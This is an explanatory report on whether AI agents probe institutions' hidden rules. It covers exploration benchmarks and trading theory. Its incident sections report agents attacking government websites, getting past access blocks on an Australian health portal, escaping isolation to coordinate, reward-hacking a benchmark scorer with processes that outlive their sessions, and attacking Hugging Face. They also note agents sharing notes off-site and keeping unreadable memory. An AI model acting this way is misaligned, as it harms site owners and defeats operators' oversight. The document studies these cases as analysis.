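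Designers can also build probing in. Alpcan and Shames give their controller a second objective of gaining knowledge, which they measure in one version as a fall in entropy. The lamp agent starts with one bit of uncertainty, and an order for 200 removes it. If a designer added a bonus of more than 10 per bit, the agent would order 200 even if it had no later orders to place. The agent in *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) can probe in a more limited way, using read-only tools to check stored notes against its working environment.

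All these calculations assume that the wholesaler doesn't react to being tested. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) cites a classic result that free information can't make a single decision-maker worse off, since the decision-maker can always ignore it. The result can fail when several parties interact. A wholesaler that receives an order for 200 lamps from a small shop may start checking that shop's orders by hand, and the agent would then have been better off not asking.

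### Do trained models act on the incentive?

The lamp example shows what an agent should do if it maximises total earnings. A trained model may behave differently, depending largely on what its training rewarded. Developers often reward success on one task at a time, so a test that helps only with later tasks earns the model no reward.

Training of this kind can reduce exploration. In *Look Before You Leap*, researchers told agents to explore simulated environments freely and measured how much of each one they discovered. Reinforcement learning on tasks alone lowered the score of a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 28.5% to 18.8%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 89.5%, so a strong model can explore well when told to, but this doesn't show that it would explore unasked. The researchers also looked at failed runs of ordinary tasks, which had no separate exploration phase. In these runs, agents trained only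 on tasks had an information-seeking rate of 1.0%, compared with 7.5% for agents also trained with rewards for exploring.

An agent can learn to explore without being rewarded for exploration directly, if its early actions are rewarded for success on later attempts. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained Qwen3-4B on series of up to three attempts at the same problem, with a memory of the earlier ones. Success on a later attempt counted towards the reward for actions in earlier attempts, at a discount that works like the weight w above. In Minesweeper, the agent solved 44.1% of problems at the first attempt, while the best conventionally trained agent solved 52.0%. Within three attempts, it solved 74.4%, compared with 55.1% for the conventionally trained agent. A simulated shopping task showed the same pattern. The agents gave up some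 early success and did better later, as the lamp agent does when it tries 200 first.

A single long task can have a similar effect if it contains many decisions. Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, trained a model in simulated businesses and other settings with hidden parameters, and rewarded it only for the final outcome. In one sample run, the untrained model checked four of eight items before committing, while the trained model checked all eight. In another, the untrained model paid 134 to inspect all 14 options and ended with a loss, while the trained model stopped after eight inspections costing 27. These sample runs don't show how often this happens. The environments also provided inspection tools, so the agents didn't have to think of using an order as a test.

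Models without such training have often explored too little. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, had GPT-4, GPT-5 and a small Qwen model send 50 arithmetic questions to two helpers, one right 60% of the time and the other 50%. The models tended to choose one helper within a few rounds and stay with it, even when it was the less accurate one. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) also found too little exploration in repeated choices between two options, including when rewards were rare and information was most valuable.

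*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents follow up on useful discoveries that nobody told them to look for. In one benchmark, documentation for a command that would return the full solution appeared in 97.54% of gpt-oss-120b's runs, but the model used the command in only 0.53%. Some of this may be reluctance to cheat rather than a lack of curiosity. On a different benchmark, the same model opened or ran a planted solution in 11% of runs, which rose to 37% when it had more room to reason, so a model that rarely follows up in one configuration may do so more often in another.

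*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on newer models. The study gave seven models simulated tasks with unreliable partners. In 15 scenarios, the best first choice had a higher immediate cost but produced feedback that improved later decisions. In one example, a model could reserve the routes suggested by two advisers, at an expected cost of 1.837, or rely on one adviser, at 1.860. Relying on one would show whether that adviser was right, while reserving both would show only whether at least one route had worked. Over three rounds, starting with one adviser led to an expected cost of 8.681, compared with 9.282 for starting with both.

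GPT-5.6 Sol made the informative choice in all 15 scenarios, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 12, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in nine, Qwen3.8 27B in three, Claude Sonnet 5 in one and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. Some current models therefore accept a worse result now to learn something for later. But the models were told how the partners behaved, what all the costs were and that three decisions were coming, whereas a supplier doesn't give its customers such figures.

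Chu and Huang also found that models treat explicit tests differently from learning through ordinary work. In seven matched pairs of tasks, Sonnet 5 bought the worthwhile audit every time but always missed the chance to learn the same thing by dividing up the work differently. It paid for a test in 29 of 32 scenarios where testing wasn't worth the price. An incentive calculation would therefore predict Sol's behaviour well, but for Sonnet it would predict too few paid tests and too much learning through ordinary work. Sending test orders to a supplier is closer to the learning that Sonnet missed.

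A model's stated reasons are a poor guide to whether it is exploring. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces. But the strength of the stated intention did not correlate with how new or unusual their choices were, and correlated only weakly with how much more of the range of options they covered. An operator who searched an agent's reasoning for mentions of exploration would find them in almost every trace, including those from runs where the agent kept to familiar choices.

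## How well do current AI models discover hidden rules by experiment?

The best models of late 2026 can work out an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a typical person. Researchers have tested somewhat weaker models on rules like those of a business or public office, with poorer results. These models tend to find only part of the rule and often fail to notice when it changes.

### Business rules that change without notice

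AdaExploreBench, by Wang and colleagues, is the existing test most similar to probing an institution. It gives a model an invented job in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity or manufacturing and a series of cases to decide. Each case consists of eight numbers, only three of which matter, and the model picks one of four actions ranked from mildest to strongest. A production planner, for example, can leave a work order where it is, reorder the queue on its line, authorise overtime or send the work elsewhere.

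A hidden rule turns the three relevant numbers into a score, which determines the best action. The rules come from the four families outlined earlier. In an additive rule, a high value in one field can make up for a low value in another. The other three families use margins. A field's margin is how far it clears its threshold, and is negative if it falls short. The smallest margin sets the score under a conjunctive rule (every condition must hold), and the largest sets it under a disjunctive rule (any one is enough). A lexicographic rule uses the first field, in order of priority, whose margin is large enough in either direction, or the last field if none is.

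Suppose the three margins, in order of priority, are 0.1, −0.2 and 0.4. The conjunctive rule uses −0.2 and the disjunctive rule 0.4. A lexicographic rule that ignores margins up to 0.15 skips the first field and uses −0.2. Of these three rules, only the disjunctive one would give a different score if the third margin rose to 0.6, so a test that reveals a lot about one kind of rule can be useless for another.

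Each episode has 12 batches of eight cases. Before each batch, the model may design and submit up to 16 test cases, and the benchmark shows what each of the four actions would earn in them. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes without notice. A new field replaces one of the relevant fields, and another relevant field starts to count in the opposite direction. The model can discover this only through new tests or a drop in its earnings. The benchmark also deletes past cases and decisions from the model's record but keeps its test results, so the model has to learn the rule mainly from its own tests.

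Wang and colleagues ran eight models through 256 episodes. Their main measure, calibrated accuracy, is 0% for random choices and 100% for always choosing the best action, with partial credit for near misses. They also measured change recognition, which is how completely and correctly a model's descriptions of the rule before and after the change show what changed.

| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Different test cases per episode | Change recognition |
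|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.25% | 88 | 63.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.87% | 99 | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.87% | 113 | 44.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.73% | 42 | 25.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.10% | 23 | 10.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.59% | 13 | 10.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.31% | 8 | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.13% | 5 | 6.3% |

In general, models that ran more tests scored higher, but the extra tests don't seem to be the reason. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ran the most tests and came third. In a separate version of the experiment, Wang and colleagues made seven of the models run a minimum number of tests before every batch. The average number of test cases rose from 43 to 63, but the average score fell by 1.4 points, not a significant change. GPT-6 Luna ran three times as many tests and its score dropped from 35.1% to 32.3%, while GPT-6 Sol's score fell by almost eight points.

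The more likely problem is the models' choice of test cases, although Wang and colleagues did not measure this directly. For an additive rule, nine tests can in principle show which fields matter: one base case that isn't at the extreme end of the scale, and eight copies that each change a single field. GPT-6 Sol averaged 99 tests per episode, yet just before the rule changed it named exactly the right three fields in only 38% of episodes. The better models mostly erred by missing relevant fields. When Gemini 3.8 Flash named a field, it was right 95% of the time, but it found only 67% of the relevant ones. A purchasing agent with the same weakness might learn that a supplier reviews large orders but miss that a new delivery address also matters.

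Another version left past cases and decisions in the model's record. This raised scores by about 10 points on average, and GPT-6 Luna went from 35.1% to 51.5% with almost the same number of tests. The past cases were ordinary work that the benchmark chose and the model had to decide anyway. Most of these models gained more from remembering routine decisions than from running extra tests. An institution that blocked every test request would therefore still reveal a good deal to an agent that kept full histories. The exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which cut its testing by more than half when it had the history and lost four points. After the rule changed, it almost never repeated an old test to check whether the answer had changed too.

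Every model that had learned much before the rule change did worse after it. The six stronger models lost 27 points on average in the first batch after the change, and in the last two batches they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level. In 36% of episodes across all eight models, the model's final description of the rule was the same as the one it had given before the change. When the change affected which fields mattered, the models identified it about a third of the time, but they identified only about a tenth of the reversals in direction.

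In one manufacturing episode, the right response to a rising output trend on a production line changed from milder to stronger action. GPT-6 Sol ran a well-designed test with two cases that differed only in the trend. Stronger action worked better when the trend was higher, which contradicted Sol's earlier conclusion. Sol kept that conclusion and sent an order elsewhere when reordering the queue would have been best.

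AdaExploreBench measures models' skill at testing, but it provides little evidence about whether they would test unprompted. In the prompt, Wang and colleagues offer a free testing tool and explain that tests reveal information about the hidden rule. They also warn that the rule may change and suggest considering more tests if earnings fall. They did not include GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or any Claude model, so the benchmark results don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

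### Games without instructions

Current AI models have been tested on the turn-based games introduced in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which come with no instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, how the game works and what counts as winning. The games require no language or specialist knowledge, and people can solve all of them.

Frontier models scored under 1% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark when it appeared in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models by September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100% on the same two setups, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the commentator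 Zvi Mowshowitz.

The two setups differ mainly in what the model remembers. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. With reasoning effort set to low, this difference alone raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 17.5% to 98.0%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar jump for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. With the two settings enabled, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the public leaderboard had got past the first. A low score on discovering rules can therefore reflect poor record-keeping in the software around a model, which an operator can fix without a better model.

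On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. If this carries over to institutions, a capable agent may need so few test requests that they are hard to notice among its other requests.

An operator may find it hard to read what such an agent has learned. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra wrote notes in its own dense shorthand, with entries such as "14+=(59,11)" for the position of a control. Even ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the adapted setup preserves. A purchasing agent with that kind of memory could know a supplier's limit even if no file stated it.

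The newest models may also do far better on AdaExploreBench, but their ARC-AGI-3 scores are only some evidence of this. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best model on AdaExploreBench, at 35% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon. However, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 3.26% on ARC-AGI-3's games and 52.87% on AdaExploreBench's business rules, so the two tests appear to draw on different abilities. The games also have fixed mechanics, whereas much of the difficulty of AdaExploreBench comes from a rule that changes midway.

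### A limited number of tries

AdaExploreBench doesn't penalize agents for running tests, but a real agent can send a supplier only a limited number of orders. In *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a fixed number of tries to find the best input to a system they couldn't see inside. The tasks included tuning a database, laying out a chip and designing a molecule. A purchasing agent faces a similar problem when it looks for an order that goes through promptly.

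GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 0.591, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash close behind at 0.584. Astra scored higher than DeepSeek on three of the five tasks and lower on two, including the molecule task, where Astra came last of the seven models. A standard statistical optimiser averaged 0.49, better than three of the models. The ranking is rough because there was only one task from each field. Still, the huge gap between Astra and DeepSeek on ARC-AGI-3 nearly disappeared on these tasks, so mastery of the ARC-AGI-3 games is weak evidence of skill at other kinds of search.

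Agents scored much higher when they could see the variables' real names. In a separate experiment on six practical tasks, Chen and colleagues first hid what the task and its variables were, and the average score was 0.465. Restoring the real names raised it to 0.595. Institutions' forms label their fields, so an agent that reads "delivery address" and "order value" already has some idea of what a fraud check might use. Detailed advice about the subject was less reliable and lowered the average slightly, to 0.569.

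*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) tested whether models can use a few experiments to find out what causes what. Each problem has four to seven variables and a hidden diagram whose arrows show which variables influence which. The model first sees data collected without experiments. It can then run its own experiments by setting one variable to a chosen value and watching how the others respond, but it gets at most two more experiments than the minimum needed. The score combines the share of the model's arrows that are correct with the share of the true arrows it found.

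| Method | Without interventions | With interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Classical algorithm | 13.6% | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.1% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.6% | 22.9% |

Random guessing scored 23.6%. Experiments tripled the classical algorithm's score but did not improve the scores of the two language models. Deb and colleagues found that the models included too many arrows in their answers, and that on some problems Sonnet seems to have abandoned correct conclusions after seeing the new data. They present their results as a calibration of the benchmark, partly because random guessing does so well on it. Newer models have since replaced both models they tested.

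An agent that is bad at designing experiments can also leave the design to ordinary software. Halving a range, for instance, takes a few lines of code. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, having an agent start the search and a conventional optimiser finish it worked as well as having the agent do everything (0.570 against 0.569). But a model with the right tools may still use them badly. When Deb and colleagues gave Sonnet statistical tests, it ran more of them, intervened less and scored 28.0%.

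### Learning from someone else's tests

Agents that share a record of replies can use each other's tests, but an experiment with an older model suggests that they lose some of the benefit. Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, asked GPT-4o to work out three kinds of hidden system: short programs that turn a list of numbers into one number, rules for which strings of symbols are allowed, and equations describing a preference between bundles of goods.

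Given random examples, GPT-4o stopped improving after about ten, while a statistical method suited to each problem kept improving with up to 100. GPT-4o did improve further when it started with ten examples and then chose its own queries. When Geng and colleagues gave the resulting data to a fresh run of GPT-4o, it did worse than the run that had chosen the queries. The queries weren't especially informative for the statistical method either. GPT-4o seems to have gained partly from checking its own guesses, which helped it drop overcomplicated explanations and notice data it had overlooked.

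This would make a shared log of past orders less valuable to a second agent than to the agent that placed them. But the finding may not hold for current models. Most of the newer models tested on AdaExploreBench gained considerably from past cases they had not chosen, although they had made the decisions in those cases themselves.

An agent can also learn to predict a system's decisions without learning the numbers behind them. Tsai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Daydreaming*, found that an outside agent that saw only finished work could reproduce up to 86.8% of the benefit another agent got from its hidden instructions. But in the case they examined in detail, it recovered one of 104 exact constants and one of 31 threshold rules. This fits the theory that copying most of a rule's decisions is easier than working out the exact rule. A furniture maker's agent that knew the bolt supplier's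 limit only roughly would still predict most replies correctly, and would need the exact figure only to order right up to the limit.

### Slow replies, fees and human judgement

None of these tests reproduces the conditions an agent would face when probing a real institution. AdaExploreBench returns up to 16 results at once, without delay. At one order a week, the furniture maker would need almost two years to run the 99 test cases that GPT-6 Sol used, and the supplier might change its limit several times in that period. The benchmark also shows what all four actions would have earned, while a supplier's reply shows only what happened to the order that was placed.

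The tests also leave out financial costs. Some limit the number of tries, but in none of them does a model have to decide whether an answer is worth paying a fee or receiving goods it doesn't need. Chu and Huang included such costs in their study of unreliable partners, but they told the models what the costs were.

The hidden rules also produce more consistent results than people do. In AdaExploreBench and ARC-AGI-3, the same input under the same rule always produces the same result. The causal benchmark adds random noise, but the noise is simple and regular. Officials can be in a hurry, make an exception for a long-standing customer or read the same form differently from a colleague. These benchmarks can't show whether a model would recognise that a response depends on someone's judgement, or would instead infer a precise threshold that doesn't exist.

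Finally, testing has no consequences in any of these environments. No one closes the sender's account, starts checking its requests by hand or has to process an order placed only as an experiment. A benchmark score therefore doesn't show whether a model would test as freely where its requests could cause trouble.

These omissions make the benchmarks easier than real institutions, but the benchmarks' rules are often harder to discover than real ones. An AdaExploreBench rule combines three of eight fields and changes halfway through. The bolt supplier's rule compares one number with one limit, so even an agent that would do badly on the benchmark can find the limit by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

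## Have AI agents already probed real institutions?

AI agents tried unusual inputs and simple attacks on several public websites in 2026, and some of these requests look like tests of how the sites' software responds. The best-documented case of agents experimenting to learn a decision rule happened inside OpenAI and involved an automated scorer's rule. Neither the investigators nor the press coverage of these incidents describes an agent that varied orders, applications or filings to find an institution's limits, but this could still have happened. The website incidents came to light because agents left traces in public archives or because OpenAI reviewed its own agents' activity, whereas test orders sent to a supplier would leave no public trace.

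### A question about school counsellors

Much of the evidence comes from Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, and its collaborators. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that on June 17 agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website with civil rights data about schools. In one run of about 40 seconds, the agents tried nine odd values in the field that normally holds a state's code, including numbers unlikely to belong to any state, a blank, and more than one state at once. The run ended with a crude and unsuccessful attack, an input that a badly protected database would execute as a command.

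The researchers reconstructed the episode from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that fetches pages on request and saves copies. The agents sent their requests through the archive, so it recorded the web address and time of each one. The addresses contained codes for a school year, a statistic and a state.

These codes matched a question in DeepSearchQA, Google's benchmark of web research tasks. The question is which of four southern states had the most school counsellors in 2017–18 relative to the number of students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying. More than 10,000 requests also carried a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6% of those combined the three codes in a way that fits the question. Cable and colleagues infer that the agents' task was to find an obscure fact, not to hack. The tag suggests that the agents came from OpenAI, although any sender could have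 added it.

Cable and colleagues say the purpose of the odd values is unclear, because they could not see the agents' reasoning. They suggest that one of the values may have been a test of how the site handles inputs. The others could have had the same purpose, since an agent had little reason to ask for a nonexistent state to answer the research question. But an agent might also try unlikely numbers to find the special code that databases often have for a national total, or ask for several states together to save time.

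The archive recorded six of the odd requests within nine seconds, nothing for the next 21 seconds, and then the other three and the attack within seven seconds. This pattern could have come from either an agent that sent a prepared batch, read the replies and then wrote a second batch, or a slow connection.

At least some of the odd values were probably test requests under the broad definition, which counts software as a decision rule. But the agents could have learned from them only how a program handles one field, not how the department decides on a grant or a complaint. The searches for school-year codes fit the definition better. Agents often found the code for the right year by trying numbers in order, which makes sense only if they expected to learn from the replies what each number meant.

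### Attacks on other public sites

A week earlier, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, had described attacks on three other sites. Their source was a security service that scans web addresses for its users and publishes the results. Agents had used it as a go-between to reach pages that they could not open directly. Together, the two reports cover five targets:

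| Dates in 2026 | Site | Evidence of a link to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| May 25–26 | University of New Mexico digital library | No direct link |
| May 28 | Data USA, a public data service | Targets, tactics and timing match a group of agents that OpenAI confirmed as its own |
| May 28 and June 9 | Library and Archives Canada | Similar tactics, but no confident attribution |
| June 17 | US Department of Education | "oai" tags and similar tactics |
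| June 20–21 | Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Same match as for Data USA |

Of 899 requests to the Canadian archive, 13 carried attacks, while the overall activity concerned divorce records from 1905 to 1911. None of the attacks in the two reports appears to have succeeded, although the researchers can't rule out successes that left no public record. BNN Bloomberg's *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026) reported that Canada had seen no indication of a compromise. Nichols's *"No indication" AI agents breached government systems following attack attempt* (2026) attributed that finding to the country's security agency.

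In the three earlier cases, the agents turned to attacks after failing to get the data by normal means. An attack can also serve as a test request, because the reply shows whether the site is vulnerable, or it can simply be another attempt to get the data. The public records don't show which the agents intended, and they could have intended both.

An incident on March 6 shows how an agent can learn about a site's barriers without setting out to test them. An agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics first requested the data directly, then went through a service that converts web pages to text, and finally tried a more elaborate workaround. Each failure showed that one route was closed. But the agent would have had reason to try every route just to get the statistics, so what it learned about the site's barriers may have been purely incidental.

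### The Australian Medicare portal

The most serious government case involved a different Australian site, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which published totals for health spending and drug subsidies. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms from AI, an OpenAI agent researching medicine spending got past repeated access blocks on June 18. Australian officials said the agent had opened non-public files and written files to an internal server. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) gives the date as July 18, but *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* (Compton, 2026) also places it in June.

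The Australian government said that the agent had not accessed any personal information, and OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the data as "not particularly sensitive" and compared the agent to someone climbing a low fence without being asked to. He also said this was the first known case of an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to the government's systems.

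The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, objected to how the government found out. OpenAI sent its warning on September 10 to a department's generic email address, and officials weren't confident they understood the agent's actions until a technical briefing 12 days later. The government closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. It also opened an inquiry into whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's security agencies had not noticed the breach themselves.

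An agent that gets past several blocks has learned something about where the barriers are, or at least which attempts fail. OpenAI has not published the agent's logs and reasoning, which would be needed to tell whether it sent any request in order to learn this. Officials' accounts are consistent with an agent that sought only the spending figures and kept trying.

### What OpenAI confirmed

OpenAI confirmed some of the activity on government sites, but described it more narrowly than Transluce did. According to NPR's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026), the company said its agents had read public information on two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, and had accessed census data. It found no use of the regulator's login details and no access to non-public information, and said most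 of the activity it had reviewed came from routine research tasks. On Australia, it said its models "took actions we did not intend".

OpenAI had not confirmed the attack on the Department of Education when NPR reported on it. The company said it was reviewing Transluce's findings. The department said it had found no impact on its website or databases. Transluce also found agents using sites of the Justice and Commerce Departments and of several US states in unintended ways, sometimes against the sites' usage policies, but it could not clearly attribute all of this activity to OpenAI.

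OpenAI had already admitted to one episode that it had not disclosed at the time. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes roughly 17,000 posts that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. Fortune (2026) reported that other researchers had traced the same group of agents to text-sharing sites, where they exchanged more than 100 messages, some to coordinate work on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa.

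If agents can leave notes for each other on outside websites, wiping their memory after each task may not stop them from sharing what they learn.

### Did the agents learn this in training?

In their first report, Cable and colleagues raise the possibility that training, in a single run or several, taught the agents to act this way. Agents active in November 2025 may have used the scanning service only to look up information. By March 2026, they were finding ways around access limits, and in May and June they attacked sites. The researchers say this sequence is consistent with learning during training but doesn't prove it.

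The November evidence is the weakest, because Cable and colleagues are less confident that the same agents were involved. The sequence could also have happened without any learning, for example if OpenAI introduced more capable models or set harder questions over those months. However, some of the activity may well have taken place during training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was reviewing its agents' internet use "during training and evaluation".

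If training did teach the behaviour, it probably rewarded persistence in general rather than attacks on websites. A failed attack produces no answer and so earns no reward, and the attacks that Cable and colleagues found all seem to have failed. But an agent that keeps trying other routes after a refusal will sometimes find the answer, and rewarding correct answers will then make it more persistent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warned in July that the persistence of long-running models gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The company had paused internal access to one such model after seeing failures that its earlier tests had missed.

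### Experiments on an automated scorer

In the website cases, we have to guess the agents' purposes from their requests. OpenAI gave outside investigators much better evidence about a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

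OpenAI was running its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through a particular flaw and prove it by submitting a piece of text called a flag. Some tasks had accidentally been made impossible, and the agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to communicate. They soon worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything, but they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way.

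The agents then ran experiments to find out how the scorer worked. An agent stops running when it submits its task, so it normally can't report what happens next. Some agents therefore set up automated processes to send information back to the others after their own submission. These submissions meet the definition of a test request because the agents arranged them partly to learn how the scorer decides.

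In other experiments, agents risked failing their own tasks. For example, some volunteered to try to take down the program they were supposed to break into, to see whether the system would replace it with an easier version. If it didn't, the volunteer would almost certainly fail. The organisers often recruited agents with little of their budget left, and one recruiter told an agent that it had no score to lose and that its experiment would save "hundreds".

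This is the value-of-information argument from the lamp example, applied to a group. An agent that already expects to fail loses little by running a test, and hundreds of others can use the result. The agents also seem to have given some weight to the others' success. METR found that they joined the Hugging Face attack partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers", even though they recognised that the attack was outside their tasks.

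About 700 agents took part in that attack. According to METR, their main motive seems to have been to understand the scorer by looking at other ExploitGym runs, rather than to steal answers. The agents spent days working around a check on how they had obtained their flags, but OpenAI had not set the scorer to make that check. They could have passed with the flags they had generated on the first night.

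METR's investigation relied on AI systems to read most of the transcripts. METR warns that these systems were often unreliable, and a small part of the activity was missing from the data. The incident also differs from dealings with a supplier or a public office because the agents had been set a hacking task and the rule they studied belonged to the company that ran them. Hugging Face was an outside institution, but the agents attacked it for clues about OpenAI's scorer rather than to learn Hugging Face's own rules for accepting or refusing requests.

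### Agents in bank accounts

Banks are closer to the institutions in the earlier examples because they apply limits and fraud checks to repeated requests from the same customers. *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts* (Mills, October 2026) reported that major US banks had detected outside agents in customer accounts. Most had logged in with the customer's permission and password, which breaks most banks' rules but isn't hacking. Some had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions.

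Morgan Stanley began blocking outside agents, according to people familiar with the decision, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi restricted them. Most banks allow read-only access or are moving towards it, which lets an agent see a customer's finances but not move money. The account of what the agents did comes from unnamed sources, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms".

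None of the behaviour that Mills describes amounts to probing. An agent that pays a bill from a customer's account may learn about a transfer limit when a payment fails, but Mills doesn't mention agents that varied payments to find one. The banks might have trouble recognising such probing, because many of them can't tell whether a user directed an agent's activity, let alone whether it was a test.

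### Two emails to a security writer

In September, the security expert Bruce Schneier published two emails from senders who described themselves as autonomous AI agents (Schneier, 2026, *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*). The claims in the emails are the senders' own.

The first sender, which called itself Tenner, said it was a Claude model with a server, a wallet holding $4.75 and 24 hours to turn that into $10. Its instructions forbade it to forge documents, get around identity checks or claim to be human if someone sincerely asked. In 20 hours, other obstacles always stopped it before an identity check could. Some sites gave it puzzles designed to keep out bots or refused connections from data centres. One forum deleted a post because the account was less than a week old. Payment and freelance platforms were no use because they take days to pay out, and one signup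 page needed more computing power than the server had.

Tenner apparently learned most of this by trying to earn money and being refused, so most of its requests were not tests. But it kept careful records and published a machine-readable list of the sites it had tried and what had stopped it at each. Another agent could use the list to avoid those obstacles without sending any requests of its own.

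Tenner also complained that websites treat a bot that identifies itself the same as one that doesn't. To test this, it would have had to send otherwise identical requests with and without identifying itself. It said that it identified itself as an AI in everything it posted, so its posts could not provide that comparison.

The second sender had studied how discussion forums screen new members. It contacted 497 sites in the Lemmy network, received replies from 477 and found that 257 required an application. Eight of those had added an instruction to the form meant to expose AI applicants. The agent chose its requests to learn about the forums' screening, which makes this the most deliberate study of outside institutions' rules among these cases. But it read only questions that the forums had made public, and it said it applied to no forum, so it never saw how one decided on an application.

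## What do test orders in markets and payments show?

In 2010, automated trading programs placed what look like test orders in a large US futures market, and the market's records are detailed enough to check whether they were tests. Adam Clark-Joseph (2012), in *Exploratory Trading*, found eight high-frequency traders that lost money on their smallest orders and more than made up for it on larger ones. High-frequency traders use programs that place very large numbers of orders, react within milliseconds and hold almost nothing overnight. These programs weren't AI agents in the modern sense, but as with the lamp shop's agent, a test order was worthwhile only if the information from it was worth more than the order cost.

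### Why a losing order can pay

The market was for E-mini S&P 500 futures, contracts whose value follows an index of US shares. Some traders leave offers to buy or sell in a public order book, and others place aggressive orders, which trade immediately against those offers.

Demand in this market was easy to predict. After an aggressive order to buy, the next aggressive order was also to buy about 75% of the time. But buying ahead of that demand usually wasn't profitable, because new offers replaced the ones that buyers had used up and the price barely moved. It was profitable only when the waiting offers shrank further after an order instead of recovering. The order book didn't show in advance when this would happen, but a trader could find out by placing an aggressive order and watching the response.

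Clark-Joseph's model has two periods. With probability u, supply is weak enough that a wave of buying or selling would move the price by one tick, the smallest possible step, worth $12.50 per contract. Otherwise the price wouldn't change. The trader can learn which is the case only by placing an order in the first period. In the second period, the trader sees whether a wave is coming, which happens with probability v, and may then trade up to N contracts. Each contract costs α ticks to trade, where α is between 0.5 and 1.

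A trader who sees a wave coming but doesn't know the state of supply gains 1 − α with probability u and loses α otherwise, for an average of u − α per contract. Clark-Joseph concentrates on the case where this is negative, so an uninformed trader stays out. A trader who has tested the market trades only when supply gives way. Testing with one contract therefore has an expected net gain of

N v u (1 − α) − α.

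Suppose u is 0.4, v is 0.5, α is 0.6 and N is 100. The test costs 0.6 ticks and adds 8 ticks to expected later profits, for a net gain of 7.4 ticks, or $92.50. With the same u, v and α, testing pays only if the trader can follow up with at least eight contracts.

The trader in the model has to test before knowing whether a wave is coming because, as Clark-Joseph explains, testing takes time. An order has to reach the market, other traders have to react, and news of their reaction has to travel back. He estimates that this takes 15 to 40 milliseconds in total. A trader who waited for the wave before testing would act long after rivals who had already tested.

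### Why onlookers learn less

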